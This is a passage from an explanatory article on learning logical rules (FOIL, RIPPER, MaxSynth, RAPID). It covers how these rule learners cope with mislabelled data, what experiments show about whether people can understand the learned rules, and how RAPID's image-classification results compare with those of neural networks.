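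- the rook shares a row with the black king, or
- the rook shares a column with the black king, or
- the two kings stand in neighbouring rows and neighbouring columns, or
- both kings occupy one square, or
- the rook and the white king occupy one square.

The rule misses two of the 32 illegal positions it learned from. The first two clauses are also wrong when the white king stands between the rook and the black king, because a rook can't attack through another piece. The rule still classified more than 95% of 10,000 unseen positions correctly.

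With 1,000 training positions instead of 100, FOIL's average accuracy rose from 92.5% to 99.4%, and the standard deviation across ten runs fell from 3.6 points to 0.1. About 34% of positions are illegal, so a program that called every position legal would score about 66%. Of the two rival learners, CIGOL scored about 77%, only 11 points higher, and DUCE scored about 34%, roughly what a program would get by calling every position illegal.

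However, the labels in Quinlan's chess test were all correct. The test shows that FOIL can learn a useful rule when its predicates and examples are not enough to learn an exact one, which is a different problem from learning from false labels.

### RAPID without the limit

RAPID's version of FOIL has no encoding-length limit, so if a clause can isolate the image mislabelled in the mix-up between K1 and K2, RAPID would build that clause, however long it gets. Wang and colleagues write that a single incorrect training sample can produce a rule that "makes no sense to users". They plan to relax the requirement for perfect separation.

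RAPID reached accuracies of 83% to 88% with labels that were all correct, because the script that stood in for a human expert took them from the answer key. The experiments don't measure how much damage wrong labels do.

RAPID's checking rounds don't correct such mistakes either. In each round, RAPID selects three images for the user to check, but only from those the user has not yet labelled, so a photograph mislabelled in the first round stays in the training set without review. The user may notice a strange clause and ban it, but the learner then has to find another clause to cover the mislabelled photograph. The lasting fix is to find the photograph and correct its label.

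### Testing clauses on held-out examples

A clause that exists only to cover a mistake should do badly on examples that FOIL did not use to build it. RIPPER, the rule learner that Wang and Gupta compared with FOLD-SE, makes this test part of the learning. Before building each clause, it splits the remaining examples at random, with two thirds for growing the clause and one third for pruning it. It grows the clause with FOIL's gain until the clause covers no negatives in the larger part. It then considers cutting literals from the end and keeps the version with the highest score on the smaller part:

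score = (p − n) ÷ (p + n)

Here p and n are the numbers of held-out positives and negatives that the clause covers. Suppose RIPPER has grown a clause of four literals for conference rooms, with these invented counts:

| Version of the clause | Held-out positives | Held-out negatives | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| table | 18 | 12 | 0.20 |
| table, no cabinet | 16 | 2 | **0.78** |
| table, no cabinet, clock | 5 | 1 | 0.67 |
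| table, no cabinet, clock, no plant | 2 | 1 | 0.33 |

RIPPER would keep "table, no cabinet" and drop the last two literals. Those literals probably excluded a few odd photographs from the growing set, some possibly mislabeled, but they exclude most of the conference rooms in the pruning set.

RIPPER stops adding clauses when the latest one is wrong on more than half of the held-out examples it covers. It also stops when describing the rule and its errors takes over 64 bits more than the shortest description so far. It then goes over the finished rule, usually twice, trying to replace or revise each clause in light of the others.

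The held-out examples contain wrong labels too, but this matters less if the errors are random, because a mislabelled bedroom in the growing set will seldom have a matching one in the pruning set. The method has more trouble with small datasets. With 39 images of three bird species, about 13 of each, RIPPER would have about four positives on which to judge a clause.

### Weighing errors against literals

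Newer ILP systems can penalize errors instead of forbidding them, but many still forbid them. *Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures* (Wahlig, 2021) lists Popper, Metagol and ILASP among the systems that accept only rules that cover every positive example and no negative ones. They would find no solution for the photographs with K1 mislabelled, because no such rules exist. Progol and Aleph can tolerate errors, but the user has to set how many negatives a Progol clause may cover, and Wahlig says that this takes considerable tuning.

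Hocquette, Niskanen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning MDL Logic Programs From Noisy Data*, built MaxSynth, a descendant of Popper that needs no such setting. It looks for the rule with the lowest total of

literals + positives missed + negatives covered

Hocquette and colleagues count a clause's conclusion as a literal, so "no cabinet and no bed" has three. The candidates for the twelve photographs compare as follows:

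| Rule | Literals | Errors with correct labels | Cost | Errors with K1 mislabelled | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no rule at all | 0 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| no bed | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 | **4** |
| no cabinet and no bed | 3 | 0 | **3** | 1 | **4** |

With correct labels, the right rule, "no cabinet and no bed", has a clearly lower cost than "no bed", which accepts all three kitchens. One wrong label makes the two rules tie. More photographs break the tie. With two copies of every photograph and still only one wrong label, "no cabinet and no bed" would have a cost of 4 and "no bed" a cost of 7. Adding a clause for K1 would not lower the cost in either case, because "table" adds two literals and also covers K2.

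MaxSynth searches for short clauses and keeps any that cover at least one positive, even if they also cover negatives. It passes them to a MaxSAT solver, a program that satisfies as many weighted preferences as possible, counted by total weight. The solver selects the clauses that minimize the sum of their lengths and the number of errors. MaxSynth also skips clauses that would add more length than they could save in errors. For example, if a clause covers three positives, no narrower version with more than three literals can belong to the best rule. Hocquette and colleagues prove that MaxSynth always finds a rule with the smallest sum among those the user's settings allow. They report that skipping clauses this way can cut learning time by 99%, and that the system copes with about 30% of the labels flipped, in tasks from drug design, game playing and program synthesis.

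The simple cost works poorly when there are few examples. RAPID starts with three labelled images. If one of them shows a conference room, having no rule costs 1, while any clause costs at least 2, so MaxSynth would learn nothing. In *An Empirical Comparison of Cost Functions in Inductive Logic Programming*, Hocquette and Cropper (2026) compared seven cost functions on more than 1,000 tasks, using a system that finds the best rule for each. Minimising errors alone and minimising description length did best overall, but neither was best on every task, and description length had the same problem of doing poorly when positives were few. Minimising errors alone works well on many tasks, even though it offers no protection against fitting a wrong label.

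Sharma, Dumančić and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Logical Rules Using Minimum Message Length*, try to solve the problem by scoring rules more carefully. They calculate the full length of a message that contains both the rule and the examples. A rule that covers almost everything makes this message longer, because the message still has to specify which of the many covered cases are in the training set. In their example, the possible cases are the numbers 0 to 9, and the training set contains three of them, all prime. The rule "X is prime" covers four numbers, so picking out those three takes log₂4 = 2 bits. With a rule that covers all ten, it takes log₂120 ≈ 6.9 bits.

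The new cost helped when examples were scarce or unbalanced. With a single training example, it was 6.8 points more accurate than MaxSynth's cost. In a separate test, it gained 9.2 points with only positive examples and 25.9 with only negative ones. Sharma and colleagues also added 10% to 50% label noise to 30 datasets and found no significant difference between the two costs.

Sharma and colleagues created the noise in that test by picking examples and giving each a random label. On a balanced dataset, about half of those examples would have kept the correct label, so "50% noise" means about 25% wrong labels. Their method also needs an advance estimate of how often rules are wrong. They set it at about one case in 5,000 for the noisy tasks, and they suspect that this estimate was too low and hurt the method's performance.

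### Random and systematic errors in neural classifiers

Neural classifiers don't share FOIL's problem of failing to finish. When two identical images have opposite labels, training pulls the weights in both directions and the network settles on a probability between the two labels. Large networks can also memorise wrong labels, even when the labels in the training set are entirely random. Peng and Jin (2025), in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, note that this seems at odds with the finding that such networks often tolerate many wrong labels.

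Peng and Jin measured that tolerance by training a ResNet-18 network from scratch on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In one experiment, each wrong label was chosen at random from the other nine classes. In the other, all mislabelled images of a class received the same wrong label; mislabelled cats, for example, were always labelled as deer. They trained for longer when there were more wrong labels, so that the network still trained on the same number of correct ones.

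| Share of labels that are wrong | Accuracy, random errors | Accuracy, systematic errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.3% | 94.2% |
| 9% | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| 23% | 90.2% | 91.3% |
| 33% | 89.2% | 88.0% |
| 50% | 85.4% | 40.7% |

The two runs without label errors differ by one point, so differences of that size elsewhere in the table mean little. When up to a third of the labels are wrong, random and systematic errors do about the same damage. When half are wrong, random errors lower the score by ten points, while systematic errors make the classifier useless.

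The difference comes from how often each label appears. If half the labels are wrong at random, a cat is labeled "cat" 50% of the time and each of the other nine labels less than 6% of the time, so "cat" remains the most common label. If half are wrong systematically, cats are labeled "cat" and "deer" equally often, and no method could tell from the labels which is right. If a third are wrong systematically, "cat" outnumbers "deer" by two to one, and the network mostly predicts the majority label.

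More data helps against random errors. On the full ImageNet collection of 1.28 million images, Peng and Jin kept the amount of training fixed, and accuracy fell only from 73.8% to 71.1% when half the labels were wrong. The network agreed with 67% of its training labels in that run. If that figure was measured against the corrupted labels, the network must have learned at least a third of the wrong ones, but it still did well on new images. On a subset with 100 of the 1,000 classes, accuracy fell from 64.5% to 45.9%, even with extra training. That subset still has more than 100,000 images, so these results are weak evidence about a network that learns from RAPID's few dozen examples.

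A network's tolerance of wrong labels also depends on the *loss*, the measure of error that training reduces. The usual loss penalises the network heavily when it gives a low probability to the label in the data, which pushes it to learn even implausible labels. Some newer losses limit the influence of such examples. *No Unique Minimizer, No Problem* (2026) tests several of them with up to 40% of labels flipped at random. Two of the newer losses performed best on handwritten digits. Accuracy stayed stable with most losses on images of tissue samples, but declined on photographs of skin lesions. With mean absolute error as the loss, accuracy on the tissue images fell to 49% when only 10% of the labels were wrong.

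People mostly mislabel images that are hard to judge, though, rather than making mistakes at random. *Architectural Robustness to Label Noise Using Variational Quantum Circuits* (2026) tests both kinds of error on medical images, using a network with a simulated quantum circuit as its final stage. With 30% or more of the labels wrong at random, the network beat the rival methods on all six datasets. When the errors were concentrated on ambiguous images, which the paper describes as more realistic for clinical work, the network still improved relative to its rivals as errors increased, but the paper does not claim an overall advantage. Errors on ambiguous images partly follow the real boundary between the classes, so they resemble a pattern worth learning.

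Learned rules are just as vulnerable to mistakes that follow a pattern. Suppose the labeller believes that any room with a table is a conference room and labels both K1 and K2 that way, which removes the contradiction between them. FOIL then gives "table" the highest gain, 3.51, and that clause covers six positives and no negatives. It adds a second clause, "microphone", to cover C5 and C6, so the final rule is "table, or microphone", with one literal per clause. This rule fits every label, passes the encoding-length limit and triggers no warning. Testing it on held-out photographs from the same labeller would confirm it. However, someone reading the rule could notice the mistake, because kitchens have tables too.

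## Checking whether people can read the rule

Anyone can understand "table, or microphone", which is why a reader could catch the labeller's mistake about kitchens. Longer rules may hide such mistakes, so the claim that people can read them needs testing. "Read" has at least three meanings here:

- People can follow a rule if they can take a new case and work out which label the rule gives it.
- People can learn from a rule if, after studying it, they classify new cases better than people who studied only the examples.
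- A rule gives the real reason if its conditions are what make something a member of the class.

RAPID labels a photograph as showing a farmer if it contains no wall. Anyone can apply this rule, and someone who learned it would probably do well on more photographs from the same collection, but walls have nothing to do with farming. The definition "someone who grows crops or keeps animals" gives the reason a person counts as a farmer, but it is hard to apply to a photograph of a woman beside a hedge.

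A rule that assigns the labels itself always gives the real reason for each label. HEPHA labels a photograph a conference room because its detector found a table and no cabinet. Readers can easily mistake this explanation of the label for the stronger claim that the table makes the room a conference room.

### Michie's three levels

In 1988 Donald Michie, a pioneer of machine learning, set out three criteria for a learning program. It is a *weak* learner if its predictions improve as it gets more data. It is *strong* if it also expresses in symbols what it has learned. It is *ultra-strong* if it can also teach people what it has learned, so that they do better than people who studied only the training data.

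Most neural classifiers are weak learners in this sense, and FOIL is a strong one. The strong criterion requires only that the rules be written in symbols, so RAPID's fifteen clauses for the orange-crowned warbler satisfy it as fully as its single threshold for glaucoma. Testing the ultra-strong criterion requires an experiment with people. In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) report finding no earlier attempt to apply it. They suggest that this was because nobody had defined comprehension in a measurable way. Borrowing from school reading tests, they define a program's *comprehensibility* as how accurately, on average, people can use it to classify new cases after studying it briefly and without looking at it again.

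None of Michie's levels requires a rule to capture the real reason an example belongs to its class. A program that taught people the rule "no wall" could count as ultra-strong if the test photographs came from the same collection as the training ones.

### What students learned from a program

The 2018 paper describes two experiments. In one, 78 cognitive science students who had taken a course in Prolog read four short programs about a family tree. Each program defined a relation called p, and the students had to work out what p meant, such as "grandparent". They answered seven questions about each program and gave p a name.

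| Relation | Students who named it correctly | Their score out of 7 | Score of those who named it wrongly | Average of all 78 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 28 | 6.68 | 5.15 | 5.68 |
| Grandparent | 50 | 6.56 | 5.04 | 5.91 |
| Great-grandparent | 54 | 6.76 | 5.78 | 6.24 |
| Ancestor | 32 | 5.75 | 3.08 | 4.16 |

"Ancestor" was the only recursive program. X is an ancestor of Y if X is a parent of Y, or a parent of someone who is an ancestor of Y. FOIL's rule for can-reach has the same form, with links in place of parents, so one of FOIL's most elegant results is the kind of rule these students found hardest. Some of the drop may be due to fatigue, because every student read "ancestor" last.

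Students did better when the programs used familiar words such as "mother" than when they used codes such as q2. Students who could name p also answered more questions correctly, but this may only mean that good students could do both. Telling students to think of a name for p before they answered did not help.

The experiment also tested whether an extra predicate makes a program easier to understand. With only "father" and "mother" available, defining great-grandparent takes eight clauses of three literals each, one for every path through the family. Adding a predicate for "parent" reduces this to three clauses with five literals in total. The shorter version helped only students who had the coded names and had not yet been asked to name the extra predicate, and the evidence for that was marginal (p = 0.09, meaning chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 9% of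 the time).

The other experiment tested Michie's ultra-strong criterion. Muggleton and colleagues disguised the grandparent relation as made-up chemistry, in which students had to predict which reactions are exothermic. Metagol, an ILP system, learned a rule of four clauses from a few examples. Of the 22 students who tried to find the rule from the same examples, 13 wrote down an answer and one got it right. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on new cases before reading Metagol's rule and 5.24 after. A separate group of 21 students did an unrelated task instead, then read the rule and averaged 4.33, so practice with the questions does not explain the improvement.

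The score of 1.76 looks suspiciously low. Five of the seven questions only asked whether the relation held between two things, and guessing at random on those would earn 2.5 points on average. Many students probably declined to guess, so part of the gain may come from increased confidence. The students had also studied Prolog, unlike most people who label photographs. Still, the result is good evidence that people can learn from a machine's rule when they cannot work out the pattern themselves, at least when the rule has four short clauses.

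### When an explanation makes people worse

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, looked for cases where studying a learned rule makes people less accurate. They measured an explanation's effect as the accuracy of people who studied it minus the accuracy of people who studied only examples, and called the explanation harmful if the difference was negative.

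Their task, the Island Game, was a disguised version of noughts and crosses. Players take turns occupying the nine territories on three islands, and win by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The disguise was necessary because adults already play noughts and crosses too well to improve much. Three earlier trials with the ordinary game had shown no consistent effect.

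An ILP system called MIPlain learned rules for winning from positions where the first player could force a win in one, two or three moves. Its rule for two moves is to choose the move that leaves you with two pairs and your opponent with none. A player has a pair when they hold two territories in a winning line and the third is empty, so this rule creates two threats at once. The rule for three moves depends on moves further ahead and takes seven clauses when written out in full.

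Ai and colleagues tested 90 online participants on 15 positions, selected 58 with middling scores, and split them into two groups of 29. Both groups practised on nine positions and saw the right answers. One group also saw explanations based on MIPlain's rules, in words and with coloured highlights on the board. Both groups then answered another 15 test positions.

| Positions | Effect of the explanations |
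|---|---|
| Win in one move | no clear difference |
| Win in two moves | the group with explanations did better (p = 0.028) |
| Win in three moves | the group with explanations did worse than before its training (p = 0.005) |

To account for this pattern, the 2020 paper proposes a *cognitive window* with two limits. One concerns learning the rule. If a rule has n clauses, each with up to j literals, and the learner can choose from p predicates and m clause patterns, the number of possible rules is roughly

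mⁿ × p⁽¹⁺ʲ⁾ⁿ

In the Island Game m is 4, p is 2 and j is 2, so the formula gives 32ⁿ, or about a thousand possible rules for two clauses, a million for four and 34 billion for seven. An explanation does harm if the number of possible rules exceeds what its readers can handle, because they remember only part of the rule and apply it wrongly.

The other limit is that an explanation can help only if applying it takes less mental work than solving the problem directly. The paper estimates this work by adding up the symbols that a program handles at each step. The total for finding one legal move on a board is 34. For a win in one move, applying the learned rule takes as much work as looking for the winning move, so the rule offers no benefit.

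The window is a sensible idea, but the evidence for its exact size is thin. Ai and colleagues judged from participants' written descriptions that online workers could manage two clauses and students four. They used these limits to explain the same participants' scores, so the experiment did not test a prediction made in advance. The student group also had only nine people after selection, and only two of them learned without explanations.

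A photograph is also easier to judge than a game. Players must imagine future moves and remember the strategy, while someone labelling photographs can keep the rule on the screen, so I would not treat two or four clauses as a limit for labelling rules. Learning only half a rule is still a danger, because a labeller who remembers "no cabinet" but forgets "no bed" will accept bedrooms.

Teaching a rule in stages may help people understand it. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) taught people with no programming background merge sort, which sorts a list by repeatedly merging short sorted lists into longer ones. People who learned to merge before they learned to sort did better than those who learned in the opposite order.

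### Explanations written by language models

The explanations in the Island Game came from templates that experts wrote by hand, which takes new work for every task. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) tried to automate the writing with large language models.

The task was to find a fault in an electrical circuit by choosing the most informative test. If eight components might be faulty, the best test splits them into two groups of four, because either result rules out half of them. An ILP system called Hopper learned programs for choosing tests. Two language models trained on code translated the programs into plain English, another model combined the translations into one explanation, and three models scored the results. The researchers chose the final explanations from the top-scoring quarter. They had to choose carefully because, for one part of the task,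 other high-scoring explanations ignored the structure of the circuit, which was a critical error.

The study had 144 participants after excluding six who took too long. Forty learned from examples alone, 62 also saw the models' explanations, and 42 also saw short explanations written by experts. Everyone then chose tests for electrical circuits, for blocked water pipes and for finding a number in an ordered list. Neither kind of explanation made a significant difference on any of these tasks (p = 0.32, 0.85 and 0.41).

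The researchers then looked at the 56 participants who had done best on their first question. In this group, the short expert explanations beat both the models' explanations and no explanation on the circuits by about one standard deviation, while the models' explanations were no better than none. This analysis was exploratory, so it needs repeating.

More worryingly, the models rated the automated explanations above the handmade templates from the Island Game and merge sort studies, even though only the templates had helped people. They marked the templates down for lacking accessibility and educational value. The language models in the study date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may well write better explanations, but a high score from another model would be poor evidence of that. Anyone who asks a chatbot to summarise a fifteen-clause rule should therefore check the summary against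 the rule and try it on a reader.

### Length, format and plausibility

*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) made sets of if-then rules like FOIL's more complicated in several ways. Almost every complication slowed people down, but extra lines and newly defined concepts did so far more than repeated terms. People also seemed to prefer one complicated line to several simple lines that each defined a concept for the next. A longer version by Lage and colleagues, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), varied the same features and measured accuracy, response time and satisfaction.

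The FOLD systems define exceptions in separate clauses. To understand "X flies if X is a bird and not ab0", the reader has to look up ab0 in another clause, and the name gives no hint of its meaning. If there is only one exception, "X flies if X is a bird and not a penguin" is easier to read. A separate definition is worth the extra lookup when several clauses use it, as with "parent" in the program for great-grandparent.

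Whether clauses are ordered also affects how easily people can read a rule. FOIL's clauses each stand alone, while FOLD-RM's form an ordered list. Muggleton and colleagues describe an experiment by Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016) that compared the two formats. People answered questions about independent clauses faster and more accurately than questions about ordered lists, and were three times as accurate with independent clauses when they had to describe a class in their own words.

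Rules are not always the easiest format for people to use. The same review mentions a 2011 study in which people ranked decision trees as easier to understand than rules, and another study in which people answered faster and more accurately with decision tables than with the other formats tested. Ai and colleagues note, though, that chess experts struggled to understand the decision trees that ID3 learned for endgames. A later ILP project on endgames limited each definition to about seven clauses, based on a well-known estimate of how many items people can hold in short-term memory.

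How easy a rule is to follow and how believable it seems are separate qualities. In an online experiment described in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018), Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim showed people pairs of rules and asked which was more plausible. People could state a strong or weak preference for either rule, or no preference. They clearly preferred longer rules on two of the four datasets, and there was no dataset on which they preferred shorter rules overall.

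The preference for longer rules resembles a bias that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found in the 1980s. They described a politically active woman called Linda, and most people judged it more likely that she was a feminist bank teller than that she was a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The parallel with rules is only partial, because "if A and B, then C" can be more reliable than "if A, then C", so people are sometimes right to prefer the longer rule. But they cannot tell when they are right by reading the rule alone. In the invented example for RIPPER, "table, no cabinet, clock, no plant" sounds more like a conference room than "table, no cabinet" does, but it did much worse on the held-out photographs.

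Asking users whether they find a rule clear, as Zhou and colleagues did with HEPHA, measures their opinion but doesn't show whether they understood the rule.

### Reading RAPID's rules closely

Wang and colleagues call RAPID's rules "readable and intuitive" and print the best ones for all four tasks, so anyone can check.

The glaucoma rule has only one measurement and one threshold, 0.31, but a reader can still misunderstand it without knowing what is being measured. The predicate is called ACDR, which probably stands for *area* cup-to-disc ratio. Eye doctors usually compare diameters, and a diameter ratio of 0.31 is unremarkable in a healthy eye. If the cup and disc have the same shape, an area ratio of 0.31 corresponds to a diameter ratio of √0.31, or about 0.56, which is much more suspicious. A doctor who took the rule to mean diameters would think it far too strict.

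A rule that is easy to read can still be badly wrong. According to Wang and colleagues, only the thresholds in the glaucoma rules changed from round to round. The rules labelled 26% of eyes correctly after the first round and 85% after the fourth, but both versions were equally easy to read.

The rule for the orange-crowned warbler went the other way, from readable to unreadable. In the first round it was "has yellow underparts", and by the fifth it had four clauses. By the thirteenth, accuracy across the three species had risen from 22% to 86%, and the printed rule has fifteen clauses with 29 literals, eight of them negated. These are five of the clauses:

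- its eyes are not black
- its legs are not black and its eyes are black
- its legs are not black and its head pattern is plain
- its nape is yellow and its legs are not black
- its legs are yellow and its belly is black

The first two clauses in this list together accept every bird whose legs are not black. The second covers those with black eyes and the first covers the rest, so the condition about black eyes has no effect. The clauses about plain heads and yellow napes are therefore redundant. Assuming that a bird's legs have one colour, the clause about yellow legs is redundant too, as is one about buff legs that is not listed here. The simplified rule has eleven clauses and 20 literals.

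People can follow each line of a rule and still miss what the lines mean together. The simplified rule begins "its eyes are not black, or its legs are not black". An ornithologist would object to that condition at once, but it is not written out in the printed version.

The rule for the Nashville warbler has a simpler fault, which is a redundant clause. One clause accepts any bird whose undertail is not yellow. The next accepts any bird with a yellow belly, a grey forehead and an undertail that is not yellow, so it never changes a label. A third clause, which accepts any bird with a grey forehead, also covers every bird that the longer clause accepts.

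FOIL cannot have learned those clauses in the order printed. After learning the clause about undertails, it would remove every Nashville warbler whose undertail is not yellow. The longer clause would cover none of the remaining birds, so its gain would be zero. The redundancy most likely comes from the script that replaced some of FOIL's clauses with the researchers' own. One clause for teachers, "a wall, a woman, no counter and no bowl", is redundant in the same way, because another clause accepts any photograph with a wall and no bowl.

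Reading each rule correctly is still not enough to predict RAPID's labels, because a photograph can satisfy the rules for more than one class. A bird with black eyes, brown legs, a white undertail and a brown nape satisfies the rules for all three warblers. RAPID is supposed to choose the rule with the highest *clause satisfaction ratio*, the share of literals that hold in the rule's clause that is closest to being satisfied. But if a rule covers the bird, all the literals in at least one of its clauses hold, so all three rules score 1 and the formula cannot choose between them. The program must do something else, and a reader cannot work out what from the paper.

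### Separating and describing

The printed rules are odd partly because FOIL learns only enough to separate its training examples, not to describe each class.

The arch shows this most clearly. The definition that FOIL learned for Quinlan leaves out both the second support and the shape of the lintel, the top piece. The four structures came from Patrick Winston's work in the 1970s, and Winston's program had learned that the lintel must be a brick or a wedge and that both uprights must support it. FOIL left out these conditions because none of its examples failed to be an arch only by breaking one of them. Winston called such an example a *near miss*. If one structure had been an arch in every way except that its lintel was a ball, FOIL would have needed a condition about the lintel's shape.

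Other learners start with everything the positive examples have in common and drop conditions only when they must, which tends to produce fuller descriptions. This would not have helped with the twelve invented photographs. FOIL's clause for conference rooms was "no cabinet and no bed", which a corridor or a car park also satisfies. Of the ten available literals, only those two are true of all six conference rooms. Some of the rooms have no table and others have no microphone, so a single clause that covers all six can mention only what they lack. A fuller description needs more clauses or better predicates.

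RAPID's farmer rule accepts any photograph without a wall because the other classes were cooks and teachers, who mostly work indoors. It would also accept a photograph of a sailor at sea or a footballer.

"No mountain" in the highway rule is stranger. It separates highways from mountain roads, but the third class, downtown streets, seldom has mountains either. A street with a building and no mountain satisfies both the downtown and highway rules. FOIL should have rejected the clause unless every downtown photograph in its training set contained a mountain. The clause may again have come from the researchers' own rules, or the detector may have detected mountains where there were none.

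### Finding bias and preparing for new photographs

Because FOIL aims to separate the examples, its rules can reveal a lot about them. RAPID's version is supposed to accept a clause only if it covers no negatives, so each clause also gives the reader information about the other classes in the training set. The clause "no wall" for farmers means that the detector found a wall in every training photograph of a cook or teacher.

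One clause of the rule for teachers is just "no man". FOIL would learn this clause only if the detector had found a man in every training photograph of a cook or a farmer. Another clause accepts any photograph with a woman and something brown. A reader can see at once that the rule treats women as a sign of teaching. Wang and colleagues collected the photographs by searching Google and Flickr. The remedy is to add photographs of male teachers, female cooks and female farmers, which are near misses in Winston's sense, and learn the rule again.

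Data can be biased even when the learned rule has no suspicious conditions, because FOIL reports only one way of separating the examples. In the twelve photographs, only conference rooms had microphones, but the final rule includes neither microphones nor tables. To find such patterns, a user can ban a clause and learn again. With "no cabinet and no bed" banned, a learner that takes the next-best literal at that point finds "no cabinet and table" and then "microphone". This new rule also fits all twelve photographs, and it includes objects found in conference rooms.

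Negated conditions are especially risky in new settings, because anything unfamiliar satisfies them. A quick test is to check which rules would accept a blank photograph, in which the detector finds no objects. RAPID's rules would label it a farmer, since there is no wall, and a teacher, since there is no man. The rule for cooks would reject it, because each of its clauses requires a bowl, a cabinet or food. The farmer and teacher rules would also accept any photograph too dark for the detector, so rules with purely negative clauses fail by accepting too much.

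### A checklist for a learned rule

None of these checks needs any knowledge of logic programming, and most take only a few minutes.

- Count the clauses. The students who learned from Metagol's program had four to study, and the harmful explanation in the Island Game came from a rule with seven.
- Count the literals in each clause. A long clause may seem more convincing than a short one, so check how many examples it covers before trusting it.
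- Look at the negations. If a clause contains nothing else, imagine what it would accept outside the training set, starting with a blank photograph.
- Remove redundancy. Delete any clause that contains all the literals of another clause and some more. Then look for opposite literals in different clauses, such as black eyes and eyes that are not black, because these may allow further cuts.
- Check the names. A reader should be able to tell from each predicate's name what to look for or measure, which rules out ACDR and ab0 as well as numbered units from inside a neural network.
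- Compare the rules for different classes. If one case can satisfy two rules, find out how the program chooses.
- Test the rule on real readers. Give one group the labelled examples and another group the same examples with the rule, and ask both to label new cases. Let some readers keep the rule in view and have others work from memory, since the two can give different results. Around 30 people per group were enough to detect the effects in the Island Game, and nine students in total were not. Use some photographs from a different source, because people who have learned "no wall" will do well until they see a farmer in a barn.

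## Comparing rules with neural image classifiers

A readable rule can still label fewer photographs correctly than a neural network. Researchers have compared the accuracy of rules and networks since the first FOIL paper, in which Quinlan used Hinton's family trees. FOIL answered 78 of 80 test questions correctly (97.5%), and the network answered 7 of 8 (87.5%).

This result doesn't clearly favor FOIL, because the network made only one mistake in eight questions, and a network as accurate as FOIL would make at least one about 18% of the time. Hinton trained the network twice from different starting weights and tested it on the same four questions each time, so the eight answers covered only four distinct questions. Quinlan drew four questions at random for each of 20 runs, so the two methods mostly faced different questions.

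The task also suited rules because every relationship in the family trees has an exact definition in terms of the others (an aunt is a parent's sister or the wife of a parent's brother), and FOIL could use those other relationships as predicates. An image category such as "conference room" has no such precise definition. Quinlan called the task an excellent testbed and promised more experiments in a separate paper.

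### RAPID against fine-tuned networks

Wang and colleagues ran the fullest comparison on photographs when they tested RAPID on four tasks:

| Task | Images |
|---|---|
| Glaucoma | 116 eyes with glaucoma, 189 normal eyes |
| Birds | three warbler species, about 180 photographs |
| Occupations | 100 each of cooks, farmers and teachers |
| Traffic | 140 each of mountain roads, highways and downtown streets |

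The birds come from CUB, a standard collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Wang and colleagues picked the three species at random.

RAPID started each task with three labelled images. In each round it learned rules, labelled the remaining images and chose three more for the user to check, up to a total of 60 images after 20 rounds. It favoured images that satisfied the rules for several classes at once, then picked a varied group from among them. The choice of images matters because correcting a mistake teaches the learner more than confirming a label does. On the traffic task, RAPID had mislabelled 77% of the images it chose this way, against 42% of images chosen at random.

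For comparison, Wang and colleagues *fine-tuned* several neural classifiers, which means that they took networks already trained on ImageNet and continued the training on the new images. Each network got 30 labelled images per class, so 60 eyes or 90 images of anything else. CEAL is a method that, like RAPID, chooses which images to ask about. GARDNet is a network built for glaucoma. These are the accuracies in per cent:

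| | Glaucoma | Birds | Occupations | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 62.8 | 74.1 | 87.8 | 63.1 |
| ResNet-34 | 72.1 | 65.7 | **97.8** | 74.2 |
| ResNeXt-32 | 55.7 | 57.4 | 93.3 | 54.4 |
| Inception-V3 | 50.8 | 58.3 | 94.4 | 54.8 |
| CEAL | 73.8 | 66.7 | 90.0 | **92.9** |
| GARDNet | 54.7 | | | |
| RAPID | **85.5** | **86.1** | 88.3 | 83.3 |

RAPID beat every network by about 12 points on eyes and birds, and it reached those scores with only 12 labelled eyes and 39 labelled birds. On the everyday tasks the best networks beat RAPID by nine or ten points. Wang and colleagues put this down to ImageNet, which contains many pictures like those of cooks and roads. (The 85.5 for glaucoma is probably a misprint. Their other tables give 85.25%, which is 52 eyes out of 61.)

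The test sets seem to have been small. RAPID's scores all match whole numbers of correct answers out of 61 eyes, 36 birds, 60 occupations and 84 traffic scenes, about a fifth of each collection. If so, RAPID got 31 of the 36 birds right, and ResNet-18 averaged between 26 and 27. A classifier that gets 31 out of 36 could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from 71% to 94%, which includes ResNet-18's 74%.

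The scoring also favoured RAPID. Wang and colleagues averaged each network's accuracy over three training runs, but for RAPID they reported the peak accuracy over all its rounds, apparently from a single run. Picking the best round by its test score can inflate the reported accuracy by chance.

On the eye task, always answering "normal" would be right for 189 of the 305 eyes, or 62%. Three of the networks scored below that and ResNet-18 barely above it, so they had learned almost nothing useful. The test set may have had a larger share of normal eyes than the whole collection. RAPID scored 26.23% after its first round and 73.77% after its second and third, and the two scores add up to exactly 100%. That would happen if 45 of the 61 test eyes were normal and RAPID's early thresholds put every eye in one class, glaucoma in the first round and normal in the next two. This is a guess, and a random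 fifth of the eyes would usually contain only about 38 normal ones. If it is right, CEAL, the best of the networks RAPID beat on this task, did no better than always answering "normal", since it also scored 73.77%.

### What the simulated user contributed

The script that stood in for a human expert corrected the labels of the chosen images after each round. It also compared the learned rule with a handwritten one and replaced the first clause that differed. Wang and colleagues had written the handwritten rules, one for each class, using their own knowledge and professional websites.

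They also ran RAPID with only some of this help. The table gives the best accuracy, with the number of rounds RAPID took to reach it in brackets:

| Help from the script | Glaucoma | Birds | Occupations | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule edits and label corrections | 85.3 (4) | 86.1 (13) | 88.3 (12) | 83.3 (12) |
| Rule edits only | 85.3 (4) | 86.1 (19) | 88.3 (11) | 83.3 (8) |
| Label corrections only | 85.3 (21) | 66.7 (13) | 81.7 (27) | 73.8 (10) |
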